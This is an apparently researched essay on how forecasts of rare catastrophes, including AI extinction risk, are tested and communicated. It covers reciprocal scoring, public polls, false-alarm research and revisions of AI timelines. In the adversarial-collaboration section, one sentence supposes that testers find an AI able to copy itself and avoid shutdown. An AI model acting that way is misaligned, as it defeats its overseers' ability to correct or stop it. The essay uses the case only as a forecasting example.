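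The study divided participants at random into three groups. Members of the first could win $100 for accuracy, members of the second could win $100 for matching the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and members of the third knew that the prizewinners would be drawn by lot. On the main measure, where lower is better, the first two groups had median scores of −0.53 and −0.52, and the lottery group had −0.34. On a fuller measure, which also counted the high and low ends of each forecast, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61).

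The method works if forecasters expect each other to look for the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting the number of deaths from pandemics over the next century, who win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could agree on 500 million after careful work, 100 million after a quick search, or zero after no work at all. If two of them know that the third always does the careful work, and that careful work leads everyone to the same number, they have to do it too to win.

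Forecasters might also leave out something they know if they doubt that the other team knows it. To reduce this risk, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance. Organisers can make this harder by keeping the teams anonymous.

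None of these precautions removes an error that both groups share. If every forecaster's estimate of a risk is ten times too high, they will all predict one another perfectly and win the prize. In the 2021 experiment, the superforecasters on the panel could win money for being right about events at the end of the month, so they had a reason to make the answers that everyone else was trying to match accurate. No panel has had that incentive when forecasting human extinction. Reciprocal scoring can show that forecasters made an effort and understood one another's views, but not that those views are correct.

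### Agreeing in advance what would change the estimate

Two people who disagree about a catastrophe can write down in advance which events would change their minds and by how much. Rosenberg (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, calls this kind of joint work adversarial collaboration. In one such collaboration, 22 people argued for months about AI risk.

Many dramatic events are useless for testing such a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of someone who sees a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. This person would still say 3% if the attack happened, so the attack would not test their forecast of catastrophe.

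If an event would change an estimate, its absence must change the estimate too, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current one. The sceptics in that project gave a 1% chance that testers would discover an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down, a discovery that would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they would have to lower it to about 0.09% if testers found no such AI. That change is so small that the agreed test would usually leave the disagreement almost the same.

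To find better questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked experts to draw branching diagrams of the intermediate events that would tell them most about the eventual risk from AI. When forecasters agree in advance how much an event should change their forecasts, it is harder for them to explain away an inconvenient result. However, the agreed change may be the wrong size, and forecasters may not keep to it. The epidemic study had no such agreement, so nobody could say why a later panel repeated the baseline figure after AI had matched the virologists.

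### Checking the steps of the argument

Some of the steps leading to an event can be common enough to test easily even when the event itself is too rare to test. In the earlier example of a three-step attack, the attackers had a 20% chance of making a working weapon, and the yearly risk was 0.2%. If that chance is really 5%, the yearly risk is 0.05%. It would take about 2,000 years without an attack for the evidence to favour 0.05% over 0.2% by 20 to 1. An experiment on the weapon-making step could distinguish 5% from 20% with about 32 participants on average. That is why the Active Site trial, with 153 beginners, could show within months that forecasters had expected too many of them to succeed.

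Testing one step of a predicted catastrophe leaves the other steps as uncertain as before. The experiment also has to resemble the real step, and nobody can test a path to disaster that the forecaster never thought of.

Some steps are assumptions in a model, which reviewers can check without an experiment. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to challenge the assumptions behind influential AI forecasts, test how much the forecast changes when each assumption changes, and compare the predictions with events. They note that the field has few forecasts with known outcomes, and suggest more tournaments on intermediate milestones. They also think forecasters should be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. This matters for AI because the companies that make the newest models own much of the evidence about them.

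## Telling the public about a small probability

Someone has to explain a forecast probability to people who will never read the reasoning behind it. A communicator could report the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 as "very unlikely", as 0.3%, as 1 in 333, or as a range. They could also leave out the year or how rough the estimate is. These choices affect what people understand, and some affect whether people trust the forecaster afterwards.

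### Words or numbers

Words for small probabilities can badly mislead. Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, describe studies in which people looked at a chart of possible floods and named a distance that the water was "unlikely" to reach. They tended to pick one beyond anything on the chart, which amounts to a 0% chance. They didn't do this when they were given only a number, such as a 20% chance, but they did when the number followed "unlikely" in brackets. So a forecaster who says "unlikely" and means 20% may leave part of the audience thinking the event can't happen.

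Jenkins and colleagues then tested what happens to a forecaster's credibility when the unlikely event occurs. They measured credibility by averaging two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how knowledgeable the expert seemed and one for how far people trusted the expert to give complete and unbiased information. In the first experiment, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast of whether lava would travel 3.5 km. Some read that this was "unlikely", some that it had a "20% likelihood", and others read both, in either order. Everyone then learned that the lava had gone further than 3.5 km.

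The volcanologist lost credibility in every group, most after saying "unlikely" and least after saying "20% likelihood". Adding the number in brackets after the word helped little. People judged the forecast significantly more correct when the number came first, with the word in brackets, than when they saw the word alone. This is a reason for bodies like the IPCC, which defines its probability words on a fixed scale, to put the number before the word each time.

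The benefit is easy to miss because the format made no consistent difference to credibility before people learned the outcome. People also said they were about equally willing to evacuate a city, or to pay for home insurance in a later experiment, whichever format they had read. An earlier study by the same team, *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, found that numbers had an advantage only when the stated probability was low.

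A 20% chance is also far higher than most forecasts of catastrophe. If a forecaster says 20% and the event happens, the outcome favors a rival's forecast by at most 5 to 1, even if the rival was certain it would happen, so most of the lost trust comes from misunderstanding probability. If the forecaster had said 0.3%, the outcome would favor a forecast of 3% by 10 to 1 and one of 30% by 100 to 1, so people would have good reason to trust that forecaster less. Numbers may still protect credibility in such a case, but nobody in these experiments read a probability that small.

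### When the unlikely event doesn't happen

Jenkins and colleagues tested only forecasts that seemed wrong afterwards, because an unlikely event occurred or, in their earlier study, because a likely one didn't. A follow-up in 2019 also covered forecasts that seemed right, in two experiments with 258 and 601 people. Participants imagined following a financial adviser's forecast about whether a share price would rise substantially, then learned what the price had done. The adviser used either a word or a number:

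| Adviser's forecast | Price rises | Price falls |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely", or a 20–25% chance | The number keeps more credibility | The word earns more credibility |
| "Likely", or a 70–75% chance | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The researchers explain this by which outcome a phrase draws attention to. "Unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, so people take it as advice not to buy. "A 20% chance" presents the event as a possibility and gives no clear advice. The adviser who said "unlikely" therefore seems to have given good advice when the price falls and bad advice when it rises. If people generally preferred numbers, they would have favoured the number in all four cases.

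In the second experiment, the adviser's credibility depended on whether the advice had seemed clear and had turned out well. Once the researchers accounted for this, the size of the adviser's numerical error made almost no difference. People judged the adviser as someone giving recommendations, even though the adviser had only stated a probability.

This weakens the case for numbers as a way to protect a reputation. When the adviser in the second experiment gave a low probability and the price rose, the number's advantage was 0.80 standard deviations. When the price fell, the word's advantage was 0.46. If the event really happens a quarter of the time, the word comes out ahead on average, by about 0.15 standard deviations, and the rarer the event, the more often the word wins. A forecaster who cared only about being believed in an ordinary year would have a reason to stay vague. (This assumes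 that the result for shares carries over to disasters. None of these experiments tested an unlikely disaster that failed to happen.)

The better argument for numbers is that people can use them and others can check them. People can't do much with a word like "unlikely", whose meaning varies widely. When the researchers in 2019 asked what percentage it stood for, the average answer was 48%, but people in the flood studies had used it for outcomes with no chance of happening. Some participants may have misread the question, but communicators still can't tell which meaning a reader will choose. Jenkins and colleagues cite a study in which patients were more willing to take a drug when they saw the risk of side effects as a number, apparently because words alone made a small risk seem larger.

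The same people can give very different answers when asked for odds than when asked for percentages. A label can also suggest a probability that nobody has estimated, as "business as usual" did for the climate scenario RCP8.5.

### A range, and how much doubt to admit

Communicators sometimes fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Jenkins and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, in which 243 people read a geologist's forecast of a flood or a forest fire. The geologist said the water or fire was "unlikely" to travel a certain distance, or gave a "20% likelihood" or a "10–30% likelihood" that it would. When it did travel that far, the geologist's standing suffered about equally with the range and the single figure, and more with the word. A third experiment, with 246 people, added a narrower range of 15–25%. The three numerical formats did not differ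 significantly in credibility, in how correct people thought the geologist had been, or in how much the forecast worried them.

Jenkins and colleagues conclude that being open about uncertainty did no harm, at least when the geologist used numbers. But only about 80 people read each format, so the experiments could reliably detect only differences of more than about 0.4 standard deviations, and a smaller loss of trust could have gone unnoticed. In the third experiment, people who were less comfortable with numbers lost more trust in the geologist, particularly over the fire, where their ratings fell by 1.07 points, compared with 0.62 for the flood. Most participants were good with numbers, so this result needs repeating with a more typical group.

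Other researchers have found both advantages and disadvantages to giving a range. In one experiment that Jenkins and colleagues cite, people who read a mistaken forecast about a terrorist attack blamed the forecaster less if the forecast had been a range. Other studies have found that people consider ranges more honest but sometimes doubt the forecaster's competence. People also prefer narrow ranges, even though these are less likely to contain the answer. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that the advantages and disadvantages may have cancelled out in their own experiments.

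Forecasters of catastrophe have much more uncertainty to admit. The top of a 10–30% range is three times the bottom, but Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic ran from 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of 70. A reader could reasonably conclude that the forecaster knows very little. That may be true, and giving a narrower range would only delay that conclusion. The Reactor Safety Study's narrow margin of error, for example, helped to discredit its overall risk figure.

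### Whether to name a date

Nobody can prove a warning wrong if it has no date, so nobody can use it to judge the forecaster. A date also tells people how urgent the danger is. But people may not believe a date that is very close, so forecasts about a technology could lose credibility simply because it is developing quickly.

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this on 2,440 American adults. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three groups that read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that the texts described experts who thought machines could replace workers from software engineers to nurses. Participants then estimated when automation would reach their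 own jobs and other people's, rated how worried they were, and gave their views on several policies.

Shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about job loss. Nor did they increase support for retraining programmes, limits on automation or a universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a forecast, those people were more worried about unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different. Looked at separately, only the 2060 group was significantly more worried about losing jobs. (The university's summary also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but the paper's abstract reports no such effect.)

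Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption, but they couldn't test this because they didn't ask people how credible they found the forecasts. The result could also be partly due to chance. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a group had to differ from the control group by about 0.11 standard deviations for the difference to be statistically significant. The 2060 group could have differed by 0.12 and the 2026 group by 0.10, so that only the 2060 result was significant even though the two dates had almost the same effect.

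If Menon and Zhang's explanation is right, people may still care about dates despite the result. For example, if a warning about 2026 worried the people who believed it twice as much as one about 2060, but only half as many people believed it, the average worry would be the same in both groups. An experiment that measured belief and worry separately could detect this.

The study's closest measure of belief is the participants' own estimates of when automation would arrive. Menon and Zhang say that people did not dramatically revise their expectations, even after reading that human-level AI could be a few years away. Disbelief is a problem only when a forecast is well supported, and those who doubted the 2026 date have been right so far, because AI has not had a large effect on employment.

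Attitudes may also have changed since the experiment. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of American adults now expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 Swedes what they expected from AI, and when. Only 28.4% expected artificial general intelligence, typically more than 20 years away, while 82.6% expected medical breakthroughs within 6 to 10 years. LEAP's specialists gave a similar date for artificial general intelligence, with a median of 2050. The two groups disagreed more about whether it will happen at all. The median specialist gave it an 80% chance before 2100, though the groups answered different questions.

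Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people may dismiss fast timelines because they tend to underestimate exponential growth, which makes a scenario like AI 2027 feel unrealistic. This is plausible, and specialists make a similar mistake when they read test scores on a linear scale, but the team's experiment did not test it. The team, which includes professional campaigners who care mainly about getting people to act, showed messages about AI to 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children were the most likely to mobilise them, and warnings about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. But people may believe a warning about extinction and still not act because they see nothing they can do.

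### Do catastrophe warnings crowd out present harms?

Some critics object to publicising extinction risks at all. Price quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already doing harm. These critics worry that a small chance of catastrophe will distract the public from problems such as biased decisions and misinformation.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) of the University of Zurich tested this with three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, about either the catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*,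 so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in how dramatic they were.

The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, and the increase on that scale was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests they had run. They needed to adjust because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

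Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of distraction. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. The best evidence for the critics came from the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. In the third and largest experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, which was also not significant.

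In every group of the third experiment, people thought present harms more likely than catastrophe over the next ten years. They rated the impact of both about the same, which is strange if they were picturing human extinction. A ten-point scale leaves little room to show that one outcome is thousands of times worse than another, so these scores can't be used to measure severity when calculating expected harm.

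The experiments are good evidence that a reader can worry about catastrophes and present harms at once. They are weaker evidence about the effect of months of news coverage, because participants answered soon after seeing five headlines. They also can't show whether catastrophe warnings take up time that politicians or editors would otherwise have spent on present harms, because survey participants don't have to choose between subjects as politicians and editors do.

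### Trust in AI scientists and climate scientists

How people receive a forecast also depends on what they think of the people making it. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used national surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center to compare American views of different scientists. Respondents rated them from 1 to 5 on 13 items, with higher scores more favourable. These are four of the averages:

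| | Climate scientists, 2023 | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.83 | 3.65 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 3.62 | 2.97 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 3.31 | 2.67 | 3.19 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.33 | 2.85 |

The public thinks AI scientists are nearly as competent as climate scientists but much less trustworthy. If credibility is the average of expertise and trust, as in the Jenkins experiments, AI scientists score about 0.4 points lower, and nearly four-fifths of that gap comes from trust. A better forecasting record would mainly improve their competence rating, where they have less to gain.

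Views of climate scientists depend much more on politics than views of AI scientists do. The difference between liberals and conservatives, averaged across the whole scale, was 1.32 points for climate scientists and 0.28 for AI scientists in 2025. Political ideology explained 31% of the variation in people's views of climate scientists, compared with 2% for AI scientists. Climate scientists' good record of forecasting global temperature has not persuaded everyone, and conservatives are the most sceptical. AI scientists had not divided people this way by early 2025, which gave them a chance of being heard across the political spectrum.

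These ratings don't show whether people believe forecasts of AI disasters. "AI scientists" covers both those who build the systems and those who warn about them, and few are forecasters. AI scientists scored lowest on unintended consequences, and someone who thinks researchers don't see the consequences of their work has a reason to take a warning seriously. Distrust of AI scientists could therefore make people more worried about AI but less willing to accept any particular estimate from a scientist.

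### What the autumn 2026 polls measure

In September 2026, after public warnings about AI from people inside the industry, several pollsters asked Americans about the danger to humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Public First, a research firm, asked about the risk for the news outlet Politico, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the results. In October, ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked people to rate several possible consequences of AI, as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports. The answers depend heavily on what the pollsters asked:

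| Source | What people rated | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Their concern that AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| The Blaze | The risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| The Pulse of NH | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, interprets the 73% as the share of Americans who believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is fair if it means any risk above zero, because few people worry about something they think impossible. But the 73% doesn't measure how large they think the risk is. One person may be very concerned about a 0.5% chance of extinction because the stakes are so high, while another believes the chance is 10% but tries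 not to think about it. The Quinnipiac poll would count only the first as concerned.

None of the three questions mentioned a probability, a deadline or a forecaster, so the answers can't show whether people believe the forecasts. Some of the most worried people clearly don't. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The 17% of Americans who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity disagree with those estimates at least as much as someone who thinks there is no danger. (They may have a later date in mind, but "almost certainly" is still a long way from 3%.)

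To measure belief in a forecast, a researcher could ask people for their own probability, $p_0$, show them the forecast, *f*, and ask again. If the second answer is $p_1$, the weight they gave the forecast is

$$w=\frac{p_1-p_0}{f-p_0}$$

The weight a person gives a forecast measures how far they move toward it, on a scale from 0 (they ignore it) to 1 (they adopt it). Someone who starts at 10%, reads an expert forecast of 2% and moves to 6% has given it a weight of 0.5, so they found it quite credible. But they are probably less worried than before, so a poll about concern would make the warning look like a failure.

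The results also depend on how pollsters find people and what answers they offer. Roser included only surveys based on random samples, because volunteers in online panels can give very misleading results. In one such panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a random sample the same question. The experiments on credibility and on catastrophe headlines also used online volunteers. Random assignment still makes their groups comparable, but the volunteers' average level of worry may not match the country's.

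The public's general mood about AI is much clearer than any estimate of extinction risk. In all five surveys that Roser compared, more Americans were negative than positive about AI. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about its growing use, up from 37% in 2021. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% hold that view. So if people doubt near-term forecasts, it is probably not because they think progress is slow.

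Party differences may be growing. In the September poll for Politico, equal shares of the left and the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In the October poll, taken after President Trump had called the warnings a hoax, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The two polls used different questions and methods, so we can't tell from them whether Trump's comments changed anyone's mind.

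People can also support precautions without accepting any particular forecast. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, several of whom had recently warned about the dangers. Since 73% were also concerned about human survival, at least 47% must have been worried about the risk while distrusting these leaders.

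## What revisions and false alarms do to credibility

People often judge a warning by whether the disaster follows. This is a harsh test for a forecaster who said the disaster was unlikely, because even when such a warning is good, the disaster usually doesn't happen. A false alarm, in this sense, is any warning that isn't followed by the disaster, even if there were good reasons to give it.

### How often a good warning comes to nothing

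A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a $100 million disaster is worth taking once the chance of the disaster passes 1%. At that threshold, an average of 99 out of 100 justified warnings will be false alarms, even if nobody acts on them. Someone who gave 50 such warnings about unrelated dangers would have about a 60% chance of never seeing one come true.

Each false alarm is some evidence against the forecaster, and the evidence is stronger when the forecaster gave a higher probability. Suppose a forecaster keeps warning of 5% dangers, and a listener suspects that the true chance is only 0.1%. Each false alarm favours the listener's suspicion by 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05 to 1, so it would take about 60 of them to reach 20 to 1. If the forecaster had said 90%, a single false alarm would favour 0.1% by 10 to 1. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* recommends that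 when a 5% warning comes to nothing, listeners ask what the probability is now and whether it justifies precautions, instead of dismissing the forecaster.

A warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. Before 2000, many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent years repairing them, few serious failures followed, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated. They had some evidence, since countries that prepared much less also had few failures. But those countries may have relied less on old software, and they could use repairs that others had paid for. So nobody could tell from the small number of failures how much of the repair work had been necessary.

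If a disaster has a 20% chance without precautions, and the precautions remove nine-tenths of the risk, it will happen 2% of the time. Anyone who compares the 20% with the results will think the forecast was ten times too high. A forecaster can guard against this by publishing two conditional forecasts, one with the precautions and one without. Critics can then score the forecast whose condition was met. The other can't be tested, which is also why people still argue about how much climate policy explains the retirement of RCP8.5.

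### Why people hesitate to warn

Experts who expect blame for a false alarm may keep quiet. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) report ten studies of this reluctance, with 5,342 participants in all. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that a very dangerous virus would emerge within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Their willingness to warn society averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale if they could do so anonymously and 4.56 if they had to give their names.

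Another study compared two imaginary storms. One had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people and the other a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected deaths were almost equal. Participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously about the unlikely storm than about the likely one (3.67 versus 3.24). The study also included a survey of 500 AI researchers, who expected more criticism for raising an unlikely but severe AI risk than for raising a likely, milder one.

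The fear seems to be justified. People thought a warning was less defensible if the danger never occurred, and so did a sample of judges and lawyers. They judged the person who gave the warning less harshly if that person had said how unlikely the danger was, which is another reason to give a probability.

The studies used imagined situations, and the differences were mostly well under one point. Even people who had to give their names leaned towards warning. The reluctance the studies found could be weaker or stronger when someone's career is really at stake. Participants were also more willing to warn once others had, so the first people to speak up are likely to be those with the highest estimates or the least concern for their reputations. Early warnings may therefore sound more extreme than expert opinion as a whole.

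Caviola and colleagues suggest letting experts warn anonymously. This would probably lead to more warnings, but the public could not check whether an anonymous expert had been right before. An institution could partly solve this by publishing each expert's track record without the name.

### Doomsdays that have passed

In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 forecasts of catastrophe from climate change, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). By the end of 2020, 48 of the predicted dates had passed without the catastrophe. The predicted catastrophe was an average of 22 years away in the 11 forecasts made before 2000 and 21 years away in the 68 later ones.

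About 43% of the forecasts mentioned no uncertainty. Scientists mentioned it in 81% of theirs, and non-scientists in fewer than half. The forecasts that did mention uncertainty had a smaller online presence, measured by the number of search results. Rode and Fischbeck infer that the media may prefer certainty, and that non-scientists get more coverage because they sound more certain. But search results can't show whether sounding certain led to the coverage. Famous people may get more coverage whatever they say, and may also be less careful to mention uncertainty.

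A record of 48 failed forecasts out of 48 is less informative than it sounds, because nobody would be around to see a forecast of the end of the world come true. The record is strong evidence against someone who claimed near certainty, as the biologist Paul Ehrlich did in 1970, but hardly any evidence against someone who said 5%. Rode and Fischbeck worry that the public won't make this distinction and will come to distrust the underlying science. Their concern is reasonable, but their review counted forecasts and did not measure public trust. They also point out that a forecast of rising seas can be right even if the flooding never comes, because people adapt.

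### What happens after repeated tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared areas where different shares of warnings were false between 1986 and 2004. When that share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes were expected to kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more, other things being equal. This is the best evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths, although Simmons and Sutter didn't observe how people responded to warnings.

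In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a warning in their area about how they had responded. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. The researchers estimated that the odds of taking stronger action were about 18% lower where the false alarm rate was ten percentage points higher. But people hardly seemed to know how common false alarms were. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. If people don't notice false alarms, it isn't clear how those alarms could change their behaviour, so the link may come from something else about those counties. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution because theirs was the first direct evidence of its kind.

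A larger study did not find the effect. In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states in 2016 and found that the actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether that person took shelter or other precautions. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. But the study was poorly suited to detecting an effect, because few participants lived in counties where most warnings were accurate. The share of false alarms in participants' counties averaged about 87%, and for almost a third of participants it was 100%.

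Anecdotes from disasters don't settle whether false alarms kill people. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes the Alabama weather forecaster James Spann, who has no doubt that they did in 2011. Almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham were false, but the national figure was nearly as high. Since 2012 the country has had fewer false alarms, but the share of tornadoes with a warning and the time people have to take shelter have also fallen. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that such a trade would save no lives overall, because longer notice matters about as much as fewer false alarms.

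How forecasters present and explain a warning may matter more than how many warnings turn out false. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports experiments by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn in which people trusted and followed winter weather warnings more when the warnings included a probability. Lowering the share of false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. Mackie (2023) advises in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* that one false alarm usually does not weaken the response to the next warning if people understand why it happened, though repeated ones can. When Trainor and colleagues wrote, the National Weather Service had no regular way of telling people that a warning had been false, or why.

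These findings only partly apply to global catastrophes. Residents of tornado country see accurate warnings as well as false alarms, and they learn within an hour or so whether a warning was right. With a global catastrophe, the public may see only false alarms for decades.

### When a forecaster changes the number

A forecaster can also lose trust by revising a probability before anyone knows the outcome. The psychologists Hohle and Teigen (2015) found that people expect a revised estimate to keep moving in the same direction. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) had people decide whether to close schools using successive snow forecasts. Changing a forecast reduced participants' trust somewhat, but getting it wrong reduced it more. That favours publishing the revision, at least when the outcome will soon be known and can show that the revision was right, as it can't in the same way for extinction.

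If a forecaster is doing the job well, readers can't predict the direction of the next revision from the trend in earlier ones. A forecaster at 10% who expects to be at 15% next month should say 15% now. Over a long series, revisions should therefore go in both directions. If outsiders can reliably guess which way the next one will go, the forecaster is reacting too slowly. A fast-moving technology will produce more and larger revisions, even from a forecaster who makes no mistakes.

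### AI warnings from 2025 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared it to an expert with a doctorate. Lovely writes in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovenian version of an MIT Technology Review article, that GPT-5 disappointed many people. It had the best scores on standard tests, but technical faults and the sudden withdrawal of older models spoiled the launch.

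That same week David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025)). "Doomers" is a nickname for people who warn that AI could destroy humanity. Sacks said they had predicted that one model would improve itself and leave all the others behind. According to the post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), the leading models instead had similar scores, kept overtaking one another and were developing different strengths. His colleague Sriram Krishnan said the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence had been a harmful distraction and that events had now effectively disproved it.

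Sacks had a fair point about the lack of a runaway leader, and he added that this could change. But AI 2027, the best-known scenario of this kind, set the runaway in 2027, so nothing that happened in August 2025 could have refuted it. Both men also worked for an administration that opposed strict regulation, and Lovely writes that people who wanted faster development saw an opportunity. Their statements may be better evidence of how opponents use a disappointment than of how many people stopped believing the warnings.

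The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, then lengthened its forecasts. Its new model of December 2025 put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the old one had (AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025)). The press reported a delay to the "doom timeline". In The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, explains that the team's forecasts had been later than 2027 from the start, and that his was now around 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives his account some support, since it announced the scenario under the words "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But because the scenario's title named 2027, the group could expect people to hold it to that year.

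In August 2026 the forecasts became slightly shorter again. This time each forecaster gave a range for when AI could replace a leading company's programmers, assuming that nobody deliberately slowed it down (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*):

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
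| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

A headline that reports only the middle column makes the group look far more certain than it was. Lifland's range covers more than 43 years.

In September, as attention to the warnings surged, the Irish Times reported that a whistleblower at Anthropic had put the chance of AI killing everyone by 2030 above 10%, and that the company's head had warned of AI taking over the internet within a year. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as also putting the chance above 10%, but "within the next decade". If both figures come from the same estimate, the retelling made the deadline about six years earlier, and the forecast will seem to have failed in 2030, when most of its period is still to come.

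On 10 November the AI Futures Project made its largest revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The main reason for the revision was METR's report from inside Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. They had lengthened their timelines the previous December largely because they expected less of this kind of speed-up.

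If METR's estimate is right, the 4% is a bad miss. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration as low as 1.3, and in that case the model did much better. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published richer data on its own research the following week and found only a small increase on a similar measure. Naam, who thinks such forecasts far exceed AI's performance in real work, says the forecasters aren't to blame, because they had to build their models before such data existed.

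In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the revision but criticises its timing. He thinks many of these updates should have come months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing a faster pace. If so, the revision was predictable, which is a fault even when the change is in the right direction. He also worries that some people have overreacted. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below.

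### What the AI case can tell us

These events suggest that an apparent false alarm need not do lasting damage to credibility. Officials called the warnings wrong in August 2025, and newspapers reported a delay in January 2026. Yet by autumn 2026 the warnings were getting far more attention, and most Americans told pollsters they were concerned.

But AI had also become superhuman at mathematics and very good at hacking, and people inside the AI companies had gone public with their fears. These changes may have persuaded people who would otherwise have been put off by the earlier disappointments. Nobody can observe a public that lived through the same months without the revisions, so the revisions could have hurt credibility, helped it or had almost no effect.

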